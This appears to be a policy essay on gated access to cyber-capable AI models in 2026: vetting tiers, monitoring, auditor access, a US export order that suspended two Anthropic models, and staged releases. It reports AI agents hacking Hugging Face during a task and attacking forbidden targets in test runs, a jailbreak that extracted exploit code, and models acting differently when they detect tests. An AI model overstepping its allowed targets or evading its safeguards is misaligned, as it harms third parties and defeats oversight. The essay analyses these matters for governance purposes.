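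US policy went the other way in August 2026, when the White House completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release. The scheme reportedly left out open-weight models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so reviewing those safeguards is fairly pointless, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models to compete with China's.

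The competitive reason is valid, because if people are going to build on open models anyway, the US government would rather they used American ones. The other reason is weaker, because the scheme tests a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards. For an open model, that test is also the developer's last chance to decide against release.

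## Who should get more access, and how is eligibility checked?

A provider that keeps its model's weights private can give some users more access than it gives the public. In cybersecurity, providers usually do this to help defenders get ahead of attackers, a strategy called differential access. Defenders might get a new model before everyone else, or they might get a version that the public never gets, with weaker safeguards.

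The provider needs to know who is asking, because a bank testing its own website and a thief may both ask for working code that exploits a flaw.

How selective a provider should be depends on what the model can do. A provider might promote a weak model to everyone but reserve a stronger model's riskier abilities for vetted users. If a model would give a criminal gang the hacking abilities of a state, only a handful of organisations should have it. Some of these should be defenders, because shutting them all out would leave them unprepared when an attacker stole the model or built an equally capable one.

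Some defenders are better candidates for more access than others. The maker of a popular operating system can protect everyone who installs its next update, and it has the staff to use the model and keep its account secure. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have nobody who could use the model.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the companies' programmes focus too much on access and too little on what defenders do with it. Hospitals and utilities run all day and can't install every repair, so finding flaws faster may help attackers more than defenders. Cost is another obstacle, since Claude Mythos is roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models. They also cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, which leaves defenders little time to use their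 access to fix flaws.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI has published the most detail about how such a programme works. It started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might want to fix the code or attack someone who runs it, and restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered legitimate work.

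At first, the programme was partly a way to restore access for users who had been flagged by mistake. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said users who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining. The company hoped very few people would need to, and planned in most cases to check individual requests instead of restricting whole accounts.

By April OpenAI was also using the programme to offer abilities that the public didn't have. The company said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to refuse security work less often.

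OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how the access levels differed in practice. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw and offered a scanner to detect it instead. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and tested it locally, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also ran the exploit against a live website on a test server.

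In August OpenAI regrouped these levels into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Days earlier, it had delayed another model, Astra, because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

### Standard, Blue and Red

Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Red adds authorised attacks, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these rights for each tier:

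| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
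| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The boundary between Blue and Red moves as models improve. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it was among the best models for cybersecurity, and in August Blue members got it with fewer refusals. By November Blue also covered GPT-6 Sol, but a member who switched to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol would get standard safeguards again. OpenAI says it is working to bring fewer refusals on Astra to Blue, so a model can start in Red and move to Blue later. Its help pages don't give criteria for when that happens. If a law granted rights to "Blue members", those rights would therefore change whenever OpenAI changed what Blue covers.

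Blue allows fewer of the riskiest requests than its description suggests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

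The gap is so large because OpenAI's models have two layers of protection. Blue removed the separate system that screened requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself was also trained to refuse, and it kept doing so. To change that, OpenAI had to train another model. The test covered only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the everyday defensive work it is meant for.

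Red members also don't always get a more skilful model. In August, Red mainly gave them one that refused fewer requests. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting flaws, and at one difficult exploit-writing test under its standard limits.

GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, has stricter conditions. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI rates it Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its safety framework (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). At launch, only selected Red customers could use it, and by default their API requests had to come from approved networks.

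### What OpenAI checks

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception. In August both tiers were open to individuals. Businesses can apply for either tier, while governments have a separate application form. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security skills, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so it assesses benefit as well as risk. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

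An individual needs a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

| Check | What it helps to establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Who the applicant is | What they will do with the model |
| Hardware key | That whoever logs in holds the member's key | Whether the member is honest |
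| Description of planned work | That the applicant has a plausible reason | Whether the owner of each target has agreed to the test |
| Approved networks | That requests come from the organisation | Which employee sent them |
| Monitoring | How the member uses the model | Anything the provider can't see |

A member's permission to attack a particular system is the hardest thing to check. OpenAI bans unauthorised testing and requires members to make legal declarations about their work, but the model usually can't verify that a client signed a contract. A provider could require members to register each target and prove that they control it, as applicants for website certificates already must. This would work better for a bank testing its own website than for a researcher studying software that millions of other people use.

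Safeguards stay the same after approval until an administrator turns Daybreak on for chosen staff or for one API project. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then has to switch it on too. Keeping Daybreak off by default makes sense for a company with 5,000 employees and 20 security testers, because a thief who steals an accountant's password gets only the standard model. It also helps if the company runs a public chatbot on the same OpenAI account, because blanket approval could accidentally give every chatbot user a model with fewer refusals.

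OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak, build it into a product or use it to serve customers, because it has vetted its members but not their customers. Resale would let people get around the checks, as Chinese companies did when they used resellers to reach Claude.

However, security firms work for customers, so OpenAI runs a separate partner programme. In one version, the firm's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the results. A hospital, for example, could have its network tested without anyone there having access to the model, which probably suits it better than having its own account.

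Google and Anthropic have built similar programmes. Shao reports that Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October. The most specialised tier took in the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier scheme for organisations that secure critical software. All three tiers include Anthropic's most capable models, whereas OpenAI reserves some models for Red. Defenders in Anthropic's programme therefore don't have to choose between the best model and the least restricted one, but the programme relies more on the safeguards that separate the tiers.

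### Who gets left out

Identity checks favour people backed by institutions. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, however skilled they are, and some good bug hunters are teenagers. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed some individuals' access to Blue after correcting an error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them.

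In April, OpenAI responded to the charge of gatekeeping by proposing clear, objective criteria, automated over time, so that it doesn't decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. This approach can verify an applicant's identity, but not their value to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. That could help a poor hospital or water utility, but does little for a researcher who belongs to no organisation.

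Even accurate checks turn away many more honest people than dangerous ones, because most applicants are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. If the checks catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the honest ones, the result is:

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (9,900) | 9,405 | 495 |
| Malicious (100) | 10 | 90 |

About 85% of the people rejected are honest, and ten attackers still get in. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever attackers are rare among applicants. The number of honest people rejected is a strong argument for giving reasons and allowing appeals. Because some attackers get in, the provider also has to keep monitoring the people it admits.

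In its announcements of the programme between February and August 2026, OpenAI didn't say how many applications it received, how many it rejected or how many approved users it caught misusing their access. When it referred to "thousands" of individuals in April, it was describing a planned expansion. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse from March 2025 onwards, but the number of banned accounts doesn't show how often vetted users turn out to be attackers. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can judge whether the checks are too strict or too lax.

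### What monitoring costs

Vetted users give up some privacy in return for weaker safeguards. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as one in which users accept closer surveillance in exchange for unfiltered models.

Storing requests is unusually risky in security work. A tester's requests can contain a client's passwords, a map of its network and flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If a provider stores them for thousands of members, intelligence services would want to steal them. Some customers therefore insist on zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict this option for its more permissive models, because it would have little view of how people used them. By November customers could use the option with GPT-6 Cyber, but only after setting up a feature called Private Safety Processing.

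A provider could collect less data by recording only when and how much members use the model. This would help it spot a stolen account that suddenly becomes busy at night, but not determine whether a tester had permission to attack a target, because the evidence for that is in the requests. The provider can reduce the intrusion on members' privacy, for instance by having software read the requests and keep only those it flags, but without any monitoring it relies entirely on its initial assessment of the member.

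### Blocked work and stolen accounts

People who don't or can't join a vetted-access program have to use models that block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, and Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting hasn't always solved the problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for vetted defenders, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

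Trusted access can also make this problem worse. Once defenders can get access another way, the provider has less reason to fix false alarms for everyone else. Programmers who only want to write secure code may not think of themselves as defenders. A more accurate classifier, like Anthropic's updated one for biology, would help them more.

Vetted users are also attractive targets. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that limiting a powerful model to a few defenders shows attackers whose access is worth stealing, and that the contractors who support a programme can be a weak point. Hardware keys protect well against stolen passwords, but not against a dishonest employee or malware on a member's computer. The provider can close a stolen account, but an attacker may need only a few hours with a model that can write exploits.

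Identity checks don't stop a model from going further than its user intended, so an honest, well-protected member can still cause a break-in. In July, agents in OpenAI's own test environments hacked the company Hugging Face while working on a task. OpenAI then built a test that gives the model a hard assignment and places easy targets nearby that it is not allowed to attack. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those targets in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and never when it also had safety instructions.

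### Biological models and data

Some biologists already undergo government vetting that has no equivalent for security researchers. In the US, anyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens must pass an FBI security check, and their laboratory must register with the government. A provider that wanted to offer scientists a model without biology safeguards, as Anthropic planned to do in June, could start with people who have passed this check.

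Developers of specialised biological models have mostly restricted training data rather than user access. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights of its genetic model Evo 2 in 2025, but trained it without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Researchers later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on human viruses, which suggests that leaving data out works best when the data is hard to get.

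A proposal published in *Science* in early 2026 would sort biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open, and the tightest controls would cover the small share from which a model could learn what makes a virus more dangerous. Databases of human genes already limit access in a similar way, though to protect donors' privacy. The US National Institutes of Health publishes summaries openly, but researchers who want individual records must apply, explain their project and get their institution to co-sign, which again shuts out people without an institution.

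### Researchers who study the models

Safety researchers and auditors need a different kind of access from what Daybreak offers. Security testers want the model to answer, while safety researchers may want to know why it answered, whether it would behave differently if it didn't detect that it was being tested, and how easily someone could retrain it.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed that companies build a research API through which outsiders could, for example, fine-tune a model or examine its internal calculations while the company kept the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only send requests and read answers will miss faults. Access to the internals allows stronger attacks on the model and better explanations of its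 failures. Auditors also need documents about how the company trained and tested it. To limit leaks, they suggested that auditors could work through restricted interfaces or at secure sites, under legal duties like those of financial auditors.

Newer models have strengthened this argument. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* summarises a workshop of around 40 experts held by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Participants concluded that tests through an API are no longer enough, partly because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Evaluators may need to read a model's unedited reasoning and examine its internal state.

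The workshop also drew up a matrix that compares levels of access with the risks they create, such as stolen credentials, leaked trade secrets and deliberate misuse. It rates each risk as low, medium or high and pairs it with precautions, such as dividing duties among staff and testing in controlled rooms. This is a more useful starting point than a single scale of trust, because different kinds of access carry different risks. For example, someone who reads a model's internal state could leak trade secrets without asking it a dangerous question. But RUSI's summary leaves out the ratings, so companies and regulators can't yet use it to apply the matrix.

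The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded US project, lets researchers examine and alter the internals of large open-weight models on shared computers. For closed models, companies that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice promised some independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This is more than an ordinary API account provides, but the promise doesn't cover every researcher or include access to the model's internals.

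Eligibility is also harder to decide for researchers than for defenders, because the provider has a conflict of interest. A company gains when a vetted defender finds a flaw in someone else's software, but may lose when an outside researcher finds one in its model. RUSI's participants complained that access still depends largely on private companies. A company has good reason to check that a researcher can keep secrets, but a regulator or independent body should decide whose research deserves access.

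## Why did a US order against foreign users shut two models down for everyone?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by telling the company that it needed a licence to give foreigners access. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

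### One model, two groups of users

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for cyber defenders. The models differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic said they performed about equally well whenever Fable 5's classifiers didn't intervene.

Anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would therefore have Mythos 5's hacking abilities without any vetting. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to search for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks, and it began keeping all traffic on the two models for 30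 days to investigate attacks.

A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with the US government and received its approval to release the model, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It was an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company without a published rule. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened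 criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to do so.

The order barred access for everyone outside the United States, apparently including Americans abroad, and for foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could still lawfully serve US citizens and permanent residents in the country. Lutnick sent two more letters over the next 18 days, and for most of that time those users had no access either.

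| Date | Whom Anthropic could serve without a special licence | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June: release | Anyone, under ordinary export rules | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: Glasswing partners |
| 12 June: first letter | US citizens and permanent residents inside the US | Nobody |
| 26 June: second letter | The same people, plus listed organisations and their foreign staff (Mythos 5 only) | Mythos 5: listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
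| 30 June: third letter | Anyone, under ordinary export rules | Mythos 5: listed organisations |
| 1 July: restoration | Anyone, under ordinary export rules | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: listed organisations, with other partners still waiting |

### Why Anthropic couldn't apply the nationality rule

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider typically holds an email address, payment details and a network address that shows roughly where the user is. None of these reveals citizenship, so a French engineer working in Ohio looks the same to the provider as an American colleague. Checking passports would have taken far longer than an evening, and a passport alone doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States.

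Foreign users were even harder to identify among business customers, because an API key doesn't show which employee sent a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees could also reach the models indirectly, through internal tools, automated agents or sales software that passes requests on. Some of these systems may switch to the newest model automatically, so a company might not know that it was using Fable 5. Other customers reached the model through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

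Companies can follow the deemed export rule when they know in advance who will see a technology. A manufacturer with a controlled blueprint can list the engineers who need it and check each person's status before sharing it. Anthropic, however, had already released its product to the public and had to determine immediately which existing users were foreign.

The threat of penalties also made an imperfect check risky. Suppose Anthropic had hurriedly built one that stopped 99% of the people it could no longer serve. If 5 million of them tried to use Fable 5, 50,000 would get through, and the government could treat each one as an unlicensed export. Cutting off an American by mistake carried no such penalty, so a company in that position will shut everyone out until it has a check it trusts.

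The restriction on staff could have slowed the repair of the safeguard that had prompted the order, because a British or Indian engineer at Anthropic would have needed a licence to use Fable 5 even for that work.

The remedy also did not fit the problem. The government was worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one. A narrower order could have required a stricter classifier, which would have inconvenienced programmers but left most other users unaffected. Lutnick instead used a licence requirement, which restricts where an item goes and who receives it. Nationality was somewhat relevant to the stated fear of foreign spies, but a foreign intelligence service could hide behind an American company or a reseller, so even a perfect passport check could have missed it.

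### Two powers and no interagency review

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

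Neither power was an easy fit. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first one before. As for the second, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for seeing a risk, but finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The firm also thinks this may have been the first time Commerce treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. (Lawyers also dispute whether using a model remotely counts as an export at all.)

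Press accounts differ on how much Lutnick explained the restrictions. Bloomberg, in a report that News Times carried, said he gave no basis for them. Reuters reported that he cited the danger of diversion to military intelligence. Both can be right, since Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one. He said the State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications but don't have to sign off on is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce.

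Kessler's answer leaves out the other power that Lutnick had cited. Four House members, two from each party, had written to Lutnick about that power on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. A rule that lets BIS skip review for is-informed letters doesn't exempt it from any process required for using a different power.

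There is a good case for letting officials act first in an emergency, because an attacker with a working exploit could strike before a public consultation finished. But the need for speed doesn't explain why no formal review followed in the next 18 days. Other parts of government were involved informally. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, for example, joined a meeting with Anthropic at the Commerce Department on 15 June.

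### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon sells access to Claude and takes part in Project Glasswing, so it had commercial reasons to want the model available. Kessler wouldn't confirm a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

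Anthropic then tried to find out whether the bypass had given the researchers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere.

| Result in the Amazon report | Weaker models that Anthropic says could match it |
|---|---|
| Identifying the flaws | Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Demonstrating how to exploit one | All eight tested: five other Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

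Kimi K2.7 is the most significant entry because a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, makes it. If Anthropic's results are right, Chinese military hackers could have produced everything in the report with a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions.

These tests show that the reported results gave attackers little new, but not how much further someone could have pushed the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart, but it was assessing its own product during a shutdown that was costing it business. A government worried about a foreign intelligence service would also want to know what skilled people could do with a few more weeks.

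Kessler had named CAISI as the place where Commerce assesses models, and its reported view counts against the shutdown. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but only specific evidence of that flaw would justify withdrawing the model from everyone.

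The administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, the order followed an attempt at persuasion. Anthropic may have resisted because, according to its 12 June statement, the government had given it only verbal evidence.

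The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios pointed out in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that one department now considered Anthropic's technology too dangerous for the government to use, and another too dangerous for foreigners. Outsiders can't tell how much the bypass and the dispute each contributed to the June order.

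### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it doesn't measure what share of all attacks the classifier would stop.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests from ordinary programmers during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. With this "safety margin", a user who gets just past the classifier usually reaches something harmless, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic had already made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the repair widened it again.

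Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked. Even a small increase would affect many people. If programmers sent a million harmless requests a day and the classifier flagged an extra 0.5% of them, 5,000 more requests a day would go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Part of the increase was temporary, since Anthropic had cut cybersecurity interventions for some users by September.

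### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model too. This worked because Anthropic only had to match accounts against a list of organisations and didn't have to check anyone's nationality.

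Oddly, it also meant that a foreign employee of a listed company could use the version without cybersecurity safeguards, while an American citizen working alone couldn't use the version that had them. Officials evidently trusted known recipients more than they trusted the classifier.

The government also seems to have been concerned about which organisations Anthropic had given access. Semafor reports that US officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, and that they reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. A list of approved organisations addresses that concern directly, but it did not help foreign partners, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. Even the listed organisations had little security, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce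 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Spencer Fane, the third letter records Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity to the government.

In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the government's testers. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports with the government before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. It said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard,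 and it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

These commitments are voluntary in form, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments also remain private, so Anthropic's customers can't judge how likely another shutdown is. Kessler suggested in July that other developers face the same threat, telling the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process in the president's June executive order.

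Government influence over Mythos 5 continued after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on extending access to its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. It no longer needed a special licence to admit them, but it had good reason to consult the department that had just shut its models down.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June, it sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under export control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

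Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* after access returned. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the settlement comes from one side of the dispute. In the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal leaves that question open. A short order is hard to challenge in court because the government can withdraw it before a judge rules and then issue another.

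In a letter that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published on 3 August, five US senators asked the administration what standards it uses to restrict a model, which officials decide, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also asked how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.

### Could a better order have worked?

Anthropic could probably have avoided a complete shutdown if the government had given it a few weeks' notice. It could have asked business customers to confirm which of their staff were eligible. American employers already record whether new employees are citizens or permanent residents, because they have to check each person's right to work. A bank could have used those records to decide who got a login, though it would still have had to find every internal tool that called the model.

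Members of the public would have been much harder to check. Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of users, and some eligible ones would have lacked the right papers or refused to provide them. The shutdown might then have been smaller, with Americans who provided documents keeping their access and everyone else losing it. The events of June don't show how well this would have worked, because Anthropic had only hours to comply and never tried it.

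The government could also have graded access by something Anthropic already measured. A provider knows which organisation holds an account, which model the account is using and what the provider's classifiers have flagged. The second letter based access on the organisation, and the new classifier changed what was flagged. Both took effect without anyone having to prove their nationality.

The government may have lifted the controls so quickly because they were futile, or because they had served their purpose as a bargaining tool. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that they were difficult to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere, which is plausible given what Kimi K2.7 could do. But the government also got a stricter classifier and a set of commitments before it lifted them.

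The five senators worry that sudden shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models. They point out that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. Figures on how many customers switched, and how many switched back in July, would be better evidence than a share price, which reflects what investors expected.

The benefits are just as uncertain. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. The shutdown kept both models away from foreign intelligence services for at least two weeks, as the government wanted, but it also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to find and fix flaws in critical software.

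## Can a government stage a release without licensing it?

The June letters cut off people who were already using the models. A government can avoid that by acting before a launch, when nobody has built anything on the model yet. In a staged release, government testers get the model first, selected companies next, and the public last. Ten days before the first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order meant to arrange such releases without requiring anyone to ask permission.

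### What the delay is for

A release delay gives testers time to learn what a model can do, and gives software makers time to repair the flaws it finds. Repairs usually take longer than tests. A delay fully protects people from attacks on a particular flaw only if:

**days to find the flaw + days to repair it + days to install the repair ≤ length of the delay**

Suppose a partner finds a flaw in hospital software on day 3, the maker takes 20 days to write and test a repair, and hospitals take another 30 days to install it. Hospitals would then finish installing the repair on day 53. If the public gets the model on day 13, attackers have 40 days to use the model against hospitals that are still exposed. Publishing the repair can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed.

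A month is short by the standard of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software. The team normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker finishes in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the repair.

The number of flaws matters too. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to exploit 588 previously unknown Linux flaws. Programmers would have to fix about 45 a day to repair them all in 13 days, or about 20 a day to repair them in 30 days.

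A delay can still help even if it is too short to fix every flaw. Programmers can fix the worst flaws first, and the public version of the model can have safeguards that keep most people from using its hacking abilities. The better those safeguards work, the shorter the delay can be. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5.

Waiting costs the developer sales, especially when rivals are close behind. If open-weight models trail by three months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, a 30-day delay uses up a third of the time the developer has a better model to sell. Delaying a release also doesn't address the risks from models still being tested inside the company that built them, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

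### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but leaves officials to define them. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the score at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials. Because the test is about hacking, a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may have to ask whether its model is covered.

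Under the same section, officials were to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Under the order, partner access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", although people often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public's, so a developer could give the government 30 days and the partners another 60 without departing from it.

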